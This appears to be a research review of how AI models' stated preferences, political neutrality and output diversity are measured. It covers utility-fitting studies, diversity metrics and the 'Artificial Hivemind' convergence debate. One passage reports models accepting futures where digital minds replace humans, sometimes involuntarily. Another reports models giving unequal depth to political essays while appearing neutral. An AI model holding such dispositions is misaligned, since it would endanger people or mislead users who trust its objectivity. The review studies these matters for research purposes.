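In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that large models' choices are surprisingly consistent with one another. If the models' opinions depended entirely on the wording, their choices should contradict each other as the number of questions grows. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the two outcomes and counted how often each one was chosen.

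They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain these counts. Their model gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². It predicts that outcome x will beat outcome y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), and the kayak should win 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts a model's choices accurately, the choices are coherent in the sense that they follow a single ranking, with some noise.

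The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Contradictory cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, whereas coin tosses would produce them 25% of the time. The utilities also predicted some answers outside the forced-choice questions. When asked, for instance, which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

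The utilities of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, but they did not test this. On 150 proposals for US policy, the models clustered together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-wing lean. The researchers plotted politicians on the same chart, but simulated their answers by asking a Llama model to respond as each politician.

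Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate from fitted curves rather than asking the model about such a trade directly. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives, then calculated where the curves for two countries reach the same height. If the curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. With a slope of 1, a difference of 0.7 gives a rate of two to one, and a difference of 2.3 gives ten to one. A moderate difference in utility, or a moderate error in estimating it, therefore produces a large ratio. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

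Critics have mainly objected to the forced choice. A person with no preference between two outcomes still has to pick one, and that pick may not show what the person would do in a real situation. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that when GPT-4o's choice was not firm, it often picked "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50/50 split, which they interpret as indifference. The utility model predicted the remaining choices better with this correction, which supports their interpretation.

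Khan and colleagues let the model state that it was indifferent, and they report that the main findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when it had that option. This is a serious problem for claims about how much a model values particular lives, because those claims assume that every choice reflects a preference.

Another difficulty is that a model can choose very consistently even when it has no reason to prefer any option. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, fifty times per task and with reasoning switched off. On a scale from 0 (the same choice every time) to 1 (perfectly even choices), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 on the English text tasks and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Swapping the order of the options cancels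 out a bias toward the letter "A", but not a bias toward a particular word or number. Some apparent values in forced-choice tests could be biases of this kind.

Habit alone probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's rankings, which stayed similar in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and in the middle of long programming tasks. It is reasonable to conclude that large models have stable dispositions to pick some outcomes over others, but it is much less clear that these dispositions are values that would guide a model's actions outside the test.

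### Do the models rank the world alike?

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to more recent models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3). It ranks prominent people, companies and countries by how often a model chooses them over others. The researchers ask, for example, which of two countries a model would rather see gain influence, or which of two people it would trust more to do the right thing. The model gives a brief reason before choosing, and the researchers ask about every pair in both orders.

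Parikh cites the dashboard as evidence that models rank the world almost identically. If so, the agreement on trees and tools extends to matters where people disagree sharply, and it holds across models from American and Chinese developers. But the design may make the models look more opinionated than they are in conversation. The researchers discard refusals, so a model that declines most comparisons still gets a ranking based on the few it answered. They also switch off reasoning and ask each question only once in each order. Two models can also share a ranking even if one model's preferences are much firmer than the other's.

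Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, found similar agreement on questions about the long-term future. The models' answers were relatively accepting of futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, sometimes even when the change was involuntary, but generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs. The models differed more on human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and on how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach describes the work as exploratory. It took about two weeks, cost under $20 to run and did not yet include a robustness test.

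### Neutrality in ordinary replies

When models can answer freely, they often avoid taking a side. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 of the replies in which models had failed to pick an option from the political quiz. In 95, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, usually with a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". In 63 it presented arguments for both sides, and in 22 it argued for only one. Only 6 were outright refusals.

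Those models all date from 2023, and the sample excluded every reply that picked an option. Still, the result helps explain why different methods give such different impressions. Santurkar and colleagues looked only at the answer letters in their survey, and found that models put as little as 1 to 2% of their probability on the option to refuse, even though developers had encouraged the models not to take sides on contentious issues.

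An essay can also be slanted even when its structure is neutral. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for one against them. The model could write both politely but give the first user detailed evidence and the second only a few general remarks. Or it could write two equally detailed essays but open only one with a warning. Neither user would notice, because each sees only one essay.

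Researchers can detect this by sending both requests and comparing the results. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (June 2026) describes a study that used matching prompts on left-wing and right-wing topics. It scored each model separately on how consistent its tone and framing were and on whether it engaged with both sides in equal depth. The study tested GPT-5.5 and versions of Gemini, Grok and Claude, and none scored well on both measures. The models appeared neutral throughout, which the researchers regard as part of the problem because many users assume that chatbots are objective.

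The same group trained a model on both scores together and reports that this substantially reduced its political bias without making it less consistent in its helpfulness. Using two scores matters because a model could keep its tone perfectly consistent by giving everyone a bland reply that is equally unhelpful to both sides. Even so, the paired method assumes that the two requests deserve equal treatment. That is a fair assumption for two essays about tax rates but a poor one when the evidence strongly favours one side, and how often this happens depends largely on the choice of topics.

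When models answer realistic questions, the views they reflect can also differ from what one would expect. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, which put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. The test varied the language of the questions and the information given about who was asking. Vals AI scored the free-text replies from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and counted a reply as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably or defended its authority.

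Ozerov found that Chinese models do not always defend the government, although many people expect Chinese regulation to make them do so. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. The scale for rating how favourable a description is reflects a Western liberal-democratic perspective, as Ozerov makes clear, and a reader in Beijing might place its zero point elsewhere.

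Researchers can also study real conversations instead of answers to test questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used an automated method that protects users' privacy to extract the values that Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations. They counted 3,307 values and examined how these varied with context. This approach avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire but makes models hard to compare, because the results also depend on what users asked. A later section covers whether a model's slant or neutrality influences its users' writing and opinions.

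### Should a model mirror public disagreement?

It is not obvious how a model should ideally answer opinion questions. Jo makes a case for matching the public's spread of answers. Social scientists now use models to stand in for survey respondents, and a model that gives the majority view 98% of the time is useless for this. A voter who wants to know how Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure also needs a model that represents the whole range of opinion. And if millions of people ask the same few models for an opinion, and the models always give the view of a 60% majority, the views of the other 40% disappear from those conversations.

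The opposing view is that if a model matched the 60/40 split by sampling, each user would get one of the two opinions by chance, and none would learn that the public is divided. A consistent default is easier to predict, and outsiders can examine it and object to it. Public opinion is also a questionable standard. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that matched human opinion perfectly would reproduce human prejudices, and they ask developers not to treat their measure as a target.

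Much of this dispute comes from assuming that each reply can express only one opinion. A model can tell every user that about 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, and explain the main reasons on each side. Replies are then consistent across users, and each one shows the spread of opinion. Models already tend to use this "both sides" format, but its value depends on whether they treat the sides as fairly as they appear to. The format doesn't help a user who wants a recommendation, or a researcher who needs many separate answers that vary as people's would.

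Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models could adopt a particular group's outlook on request, for example by telling them to answer as a Democrat would. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but they still represented the groups they had represented poorly at the start less well than the others. If the method worked better, it might encourage echo chambers, in which people hear only views they already hold.

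Training a model directly on the public's answers had a larger effect in Jo's experiments. On questions that were not in the training data, the small Llama model's average distance from the public fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A version that Jo trained to match the spread of answers in the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular replies to a survey, unexpectedly lost its ability to write creatively.

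## How the variety of outputs is measured

To show that a model's output is repetitive, researchers need a number for how much a set of texts varies. There are many such measures, and two of them can give opposite results for the same texts. Some count words, some compare meanings, and others count answers that a person or program has sorted into groups.

### Counting word sequences

The simplest measure, usually called distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them different, so the score for single words is 5/8, or 0.63. For two-word sequences, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

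Longer texts get lower scores because common words recur. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed this on several collections of conversations and proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides by the number of different sequences that random draws from the vocabulary would produce:

EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T) )

U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences, and V is the vocabulary size. If V is 1,000, a 100-word text with 60 different words and a 1,000-word text with 400 both score 0.63, although their uncorrected scores are 0.60 and 0.40. The correction is smaller when the vocabulary is much larger than the text. If V is 100,000, it changes the score of a 1,000-word text by about 0.5%.

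Neither version takes meaning into account. "The film was dull" and "That movie bored me" have no words in common, so together they get the highest possible distinct-n score.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding models turn each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common measure of this type averages the cosine over all pairs of the K texts and subtracts the result from 1:

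D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Very different sets of outputs can have the same average similarity. Suppose eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river and the other two use different images. If each pair of river metaphors has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.7, the average is about 0.82. Ten mild rewordings of a single metaphor could have the same average.

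*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, or how different the topics were. Several measures beat average pairwise distance on all three properties. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best overall. Su and colleagues also found papers that use the same name for different calculations, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

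Contradiction scores use a different kind of model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the results for the two directions. They then subtract the average over all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, a score near 1 that they are mostly logically unrelated, and a score above 1 that they tend to conflict. On contested topics, a version of Olmo 3 trained for reasoning scored above 1 even though its answers had become much more alike as measured by embeddings. The researchers could not tell whether the answers reflected a range of views or were just inconsistent.

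*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that converts pairwise similarities into something like a count. It puts the similarities of n texts into an n × n table, divides the table by n and calculates its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The Vendi Score of n texts is 1 if the texts are all identical and n if their embedding vectors are all at right angles to each other. The score depends heavily on how the embedding model spaces its vectors, so it can't be read as a number of ideas. Ten answers with ten different ideas score only about 3.2 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, a realistic value for answers to the same prompt.

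### Counting answers

If someone has already sorted the answers into groups, the shares of the groups are enough to measure variety. For shares pᵢ, the entropy and the effective number are

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

The effective number is how many equally common answers would give the same entropy. For the ten metaphors, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 0.639 and the effective number is about 1.89. Five rivers and five weavers would give exactly 2, which is almost the same even though neither metaphor dominates. Because the effective number doesn't show whether one answer dominates, a study should also report the shares.

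In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each reply compared time to. Among the 617 replies that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, although 85.1% of those replies used a river and no other image was nearly as common. When the researchers included replies that listed several metaphors and counted every image, the effective number rose to 6.23. The measured variety therefore depends partly on how researchers define an answer.

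The effective number also depends on how much weight rare answers get. Another version of it is the inverse of the collision probability, Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two random answers match. For the ten metaphors, the collision probability is 0.66 and its inverse is 1.52. This is lower than the earlier figure of 1.89 because squaring the shares gives rare answers less weight. Ecologists use both versions to count species, and both belong to a family called the Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the whole family.

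Surprisal measures how unusual a single answer is:

s = −log₂ p

An answer with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. In the one-word census, Parikh used surprisal to score each model's answers by how common they were among all the other models. Parikh added 1 to every count so that an answer no other model gave would not have infinite surprisal. Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

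A model that repeats itself, as Claude Fable 5 did with gouda, can also have a high average. Parikh therefore also reports the number of different answers each model gave, divided by the number of attempts.

Comparing one-word answers by exact match requires no embedding model or judge, only rules for merging plurals and spelling variants. But it cannot measure tone, structure or plot, and the one-word limit can change the answer. When the models had to name a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso. Without the limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

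### Wording and content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant distinguished the content of a text, which is its meaning, from its form, which is how that meaning is expressed. This distinction explains many disagreements between measures. They asked crowd workers to reply to someone who asked what they had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", which differ in both form and content. Another included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", which differ only in form.

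Tevet and Berant compared the measures in two tests. In the first, language models of the time produced text at different temperatures. Distinct-n had correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature across three tasks, higher than those of human ratings. In the second, workers wrote five replies with different content and then reworded one of them five times. The correlation between distinct-n and variety of content was only 0.33 to 0.57, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for a sentence-embedding measure and 0.63 to 0.85 for human raters. The embedding measures did worse on a subset of examples where differences in form did not predict differences in content, so their earlier scores had partly reflected wording.

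The two kinds of measure still disagree on newer text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between them on sentences about everyday situations. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on story writing, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base version of Olmo 3 to 0.80 for the reasoning version, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher using only one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions about whether post-training had made the stories more varied, depending on which one they chose. The reasoning version probably used more varied wording to tell more similar stories.

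An embedding measure can also score a reply as unusual in content when only its form is unusual. In Parikh's pilot study, such a measure ranked Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the model with the most unusual content. On inspection, the high ranking was due to Ernie's long replies and formatting. When Ernie had to answer in one word, its answers were more conventional than most models' and none was unique to it.

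### Variety among good answers

A model can score high on most of these measures by writing nonsense, since random words rarely repeat and random sentences cover many topics. Phi-4 led Parikh's ranking partly because of mistakes. In a hand-checked sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

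Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only good answers. The models they tested wrote programs for 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. If a model writes sixteen programs and only four are valid, each doing something different, it scores 4/16. If another model writes sixteen and fourteen are valid, but they do only seven different things, it scores 7/16, even though its valid programs repeat more.

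In the experiments, preference-tuned models often scored lower than base and SFT models on measures of variety that ignored quality, but higher on measures that accounted for it, in both programming and creative writing. In programming, they scored higher because far more of their programs worked, even though their valid programs were less varied than those of the other models.

Such a score can still count failures as variety, depending on how it is defined. Shypula and colleagues also define a version that compares programs in pairs and treats a working program and a broken one as completely different. By that definition, a set of eight identical working programs and eight broken ones scores 0.53, while a set of sixteen identical working programs scores 0. Their version for creative writing avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two texts by the quality of both.

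Karouzos and colleagues measure variety twice, once for all answers and once for correct answers only. If post-training reduces only the first figure, it has mostly removed errors, but if it reduces both, the correct answers have also become more alike. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with less than 10% on one programming test.

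Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,000 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on them. It matched the human labels on 79% of a further 100 pairs, although the paper's appendix gives its accuracy as 71%. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups, and distinctₖ is the number of groups among k answers.

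A second score adds quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8:

utilityₖ = ((1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)) · Σ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model. With ten answers, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores about 2.2, while a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5. The table shows some of the results, all for models that have since been replaced.

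| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama gave the most varied answers but had a lower utility score than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B, also very small, did well on both variety and utility. NoveltyBench counts two stories with the same plot and different character names as the same, so a model's score would hardly change if it stopped naming every character Elara.

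### Similar compared with what?

A cosine of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a null, the value expected if the texts had not converged. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two nulls using 43 models' answers to a set of open-ended prompts. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine of about 0.11. A cosine of 0.8 is far higher, but any answers to the same prompt will exceed 0.11 if they stay on topic.

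Their stricter null was the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarities were 0.72 and 0.70, respectively. A cosine of 0.8 is only slightly higher. The next section covers a dispute over using 0.8 as a threshold for convergence, which depends on this choice of null. The stricter null may be too strict, because all the answers came from models. If models share a style that makes different ideas sound alike, the null includes part of the sameness it is supposed to test for.

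Human answers to the same prompt avoid this problem and are the right comparison for the claim that AI text is narrower than the text it replaces. People also repeat each other. For example, the river has been a common metaphor for time since ancient Greece, so a model that favours it may reflect human habit. In Parikh's census, the effective number of answers, averaged over 14 categories, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Each model was counted once because each person had given one answer.

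Whether a model is compared with one person or a group matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, one person will probably name the same best car every time, while a group will name many. Ten answers from one model therefore look repetitive compared with answers from ten people, but quite normal compared with ten answers from the same person. The comparison with a group is more relevant if the model serves many users.

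Good human answers for comparison are hard to get. The eight people who answered the NoveltyBench prompts were its authors and all came from one institution, and Parikh's participants were American undergraduates. A broader group would probably vary more, so both comparisons may understate human variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect new answers from crowd workers but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

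### When models vary too much

A human baseline also makes it possible to find that a model varies more than people do, which researchers call over-dispersion. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide a model's collision probability by that of the people it should represent:

R = C(model) / C(people)

An R above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and an R below 1 means it varies too much. In the earlier example, the public split 60/40 has a C of 0.52 and the model that gave the majority view 98% of the time has a C of 0.96, so R is about 1.85. The model with the public's shares reversed has an R of exactly 1, so R cannot detect a lean toward one view.

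Skobelev and colleagues tested four small open models before training them further. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was closest to the human level. When the models wrote programs, the researchers measured how similar the programs were in structure, because complete programs almost never match exactly. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both of Google's Gemma models less varied than human programmers and both of Alibaba's Qwen models more varied.

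However, the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python code. Some of the extra variety may therefore have come from wrong answers. Comparing only correct programs could show how much.

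## Whether different models give the same answers

Researchers have used two main methods to test whether models trained separately by rival companies give the same answers. Some compare the embeddings of full replies, and others count how often one-word answers match exactly. Both methods show agreement, but the embedding results are harder to interpret.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared over 70 models on requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They took 37,426 short English requests from a public collection of conversations and had GPT-4o select those that could have many good answers, which left 26,070. According to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington computer science school where the project was based, 58% of these asked for creative writing or similar content and 15.2% asked for ideas.

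To check GPT-4o's selection, the researchers showed 100 of the requests to 86 people, with three people judging each. The majority agreed that 89% of the requests were open-ended, but the judges differed on how open-ended they were. In 35% of the judgements, a request had more than twenty reasonable answers, and in 19% it had fewer than three. Even models with nothing in common would sometimes give the same answer to requests with so few reasonable answers.

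In the main experiment, each model answered 100 of the requests 50 times. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. These averages suggest that a model's answers are usually closer to its own other answers than to another model's. However, the paper's abstract emphasizes the agreement between models more than the repetition within them, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgements, describes the agreement between models as "even stronger".

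Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate in their critique of the study that they would come from about 22 if nothing in the answers distinguished one model from another. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 varied writers, so it is unclear whether eight is high.

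### How people and reward models rated the answers

People do not always share a clear preference that would justify different models giving the same answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent ratings for each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs of answers, 31,250 ratings in total. For some pairs, the raters split almost evenly across all five options, from "much better" to "much worse".

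The researchers then compared the average human rating of each answer with three kinds of automatic score. The correlation was 0.36 for the probability that language models assigned to the answer, 0.33 for reward models' scores and 0.31 for the scores of AI judges, which are language models asked to grade answers. Among the 90 answers that raters disagreed about most, it fell to 0.05 for language models' probabilities and 0.23 for reward models. If a reward model gives very different scores to answers that people like equally, training will favour one of them even though people have no preference.

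The size of this drop depends on how the researchers selected the contested answers. When they used the share of raters outside the majority instead of the overall spread of ratings, the reward models' correlation was 0.38, slightly above its level for all answers. The correlations also fell among answers with similar average ratings, but some of that fall is statistical, because there is less variation to predict and even an equally accurate reward model would have a lower correlation.

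### One dominant metaphor

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions and reported two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 mostly newer models and did not reproduce this pattern. They counted every metaphor in all 750 replies and found a river in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 images were less common. Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained the original replies of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues. A river appeared in 90.2% of those, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets of replies therefore have one dominant image and many much less common ones, with no second cluster of comparable size.

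The two-dimensional plot probably made the answers look simpler than they were. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation between embeddings. The example topic, time, also produced unusually similar answers. Of twelve topics, including love, silence and food, it produced the least variety within models and the third least across all models together.

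This correction makes the models look more concentrated in one respect, because a single image in 90% of replies is a narrower result than two equal clusters. The tail shows that models can produce other metaphors without special instructions, although most users of most models would still get the river. Much of the tail comes from five models that often gave several metaphors in one reply, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in a reply that offered just one.

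### How much similarity remains

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to treating a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Under their stricter null, which pairs answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how researchers decide which ideas are different. A pair can therefore exceed the threshold even if its answers express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The averages for pairs of models, which start at 0.71, are also less striking given that this null's median is just over 0.7.

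Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor requests, so models from 2025 and 2026 still repeat themselves in this way.

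The remaining effect still doesn't show that models agree more than people do. If some answers in a set share an idea, pairs from that set will exceed 0.8 similarity more often than pairs chosen because their ideas differ. A group of people writing about time would pass the same test if a few of them compared it to a river. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from one model repeating itself and how much comes from different models agreeing.

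Jiang and colleagues published a revision of their paper on 6 October 2026, within weeks of the critique. It describes the time metaphors as "two visually prominent regions", where the original said they "form just two primary clusters". It also acknowledges that the comparison with unrelated prompts is "not a matched baseline", and it softens the conclusion that developers must solve the problem in training. The main figures of 79% and 0.71 to 0.82 are unchanged, and the abstract still calls the effect "pronounced". The revised claims are closer to what the data can support, but the paper still lacks a comparison with human answers.

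### The one-word census

Parikh's census avoids the problem of choosing a similarity threshold. In the October 2026 version, 105 models from more than twenty developers each received 96 prompts eight times. The prompts included "Name a tree", "Name a virtue" and a request for any word. Nearly all the replies were usable, giving 78,348 answers.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Sahara accounted for 99% of deserts, quartz for 98% of minerals, and hammer and oak for 95% of tools and trees, respectively. Other categories were much more varied. Honesty, the most common virtue, had a share of only 23%, and the median share for the top answer across categories was 58%. "Serendipity", at 46% of the free choices, is below that median but more surprising, because the models could have picked any word.

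As a rough estimate, if someone consulted three assistants and each answer were a random draw from the census, all three would name an oak 86% of the time (0.95³). In the median category, all three would give the top answer only about 20% of the time (0.58³).

Agreement was higher among models from major developers. The top answer had an average share of 64% in those 87 models, compared with 56% in the other 18, most of which are small or tuned to play characters. The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement, since oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies without it. The limit did matter for categories made up of people's names.

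Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. A model that rarely gives the most common answer can therefore look independent while giving the second most common one almost every time.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers in Parikh's ranking by average surprisal, and several Gemini, Grok and other Claude models came close. The most unusual answers came mainly from models with light post-training or training for role-play. Many of these models became much more conventional at a temperature of 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, so their originality came largely from random sampling. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers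 in their default setting than with reasoning switched off.

Related models also share some unusual answers. When Parikh pooled the pairs of models by family, the most similar model was from the same family for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from their general habits. Parikh found no single pair, among all 5,460, that agreed on rare answers more than their general habits would predict, but 96 prompts are too few to detect much in one pair.

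### Comparison with people

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published surveys of American students. The top answer's share averaged 69% for models and 36% for students, and it was larger for the models in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was occupation, where "doctor" made up 32% of the models' answers and 33% of the students'. The other was country, because most students named their own.

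The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first, whereas each model answered eight separate requests for one word. Counting each model only once made little difference. With that count, the top answer in the 14 categories with complete human data had 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'.

In 92% of cases, at least one student had given the same answer as the model, but the models and the students had the same favourite answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. The models' answers are therefore not just an exaggerated version of these students' preferences. Some of the mismatch may be due to the students' age and nationality.

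In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave models longer creative tasks from standard creativity tests and found that their answers were much more alike than people's. The difference remained after they accounted for how the answers were structured, so a shared format cannot fully explain it. *Artificial Hivemind* lacks this comparison with people, but it covers everyday requests rather than creativity tests.

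Different models also express similar emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares how models and people from different cultures express emotions towards others. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. With one exception, involving Qwen, the models formed a tight group clearly separate from the human respondents.

### Why common words do not win

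The census results don't seem to come from models simply picking the words they have seen most often. Parikh tested this explanation with a list of word frequencies from several large text collections. Among the answers models gave in each category, their favourite was also the most common word on that list in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, but models gave it for only 4 of 828 vegetables. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models chose freely.

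Word frequency has some influence. Within a category, models tended to give more common words more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But if they had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the actual 63%.

The test counts words regardless of context, so how often a word appears in particular contexts could still explain the models' choices. "Carrot" may be rarer than "potato" overall but more common where a text gives an example of a vegetable, and a model that predicts the next word learns from such contexts. Fortier and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis of metaphors, that frequency in the training text alone could not predict which images a model would favour.

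### Whether models are becoming more alike

Studies disagree about whether models' answers are becoming more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested three years of model releases in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, using the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The variety of the answers, as measured by embeddings, fell significantly over time. Patel and colleagues suggest that models may be converging, but they call their analysis preliminary.

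*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reaches a different conclusion using 25 measures of content and form. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but answers from different models did not. Current models tend to express similar content in different words and layouts. Both content and form affected people's judgements of how similar answers were, but embeddings of whole replies captured content only partly and form hardly at all. The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because growing repetition within each model can reduce total variety even if the models do not become more like one another.

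In the census, the trend varies by developer. The table lists selected models in order of release, with the average surprisal of each in bits. Lower surprisal means more conventional answers.

| Developer | Earlier | Middle | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.34 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-5: 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 1.82 | Grok 4.5: 1.17 | Grok 4.7: 1.20 |
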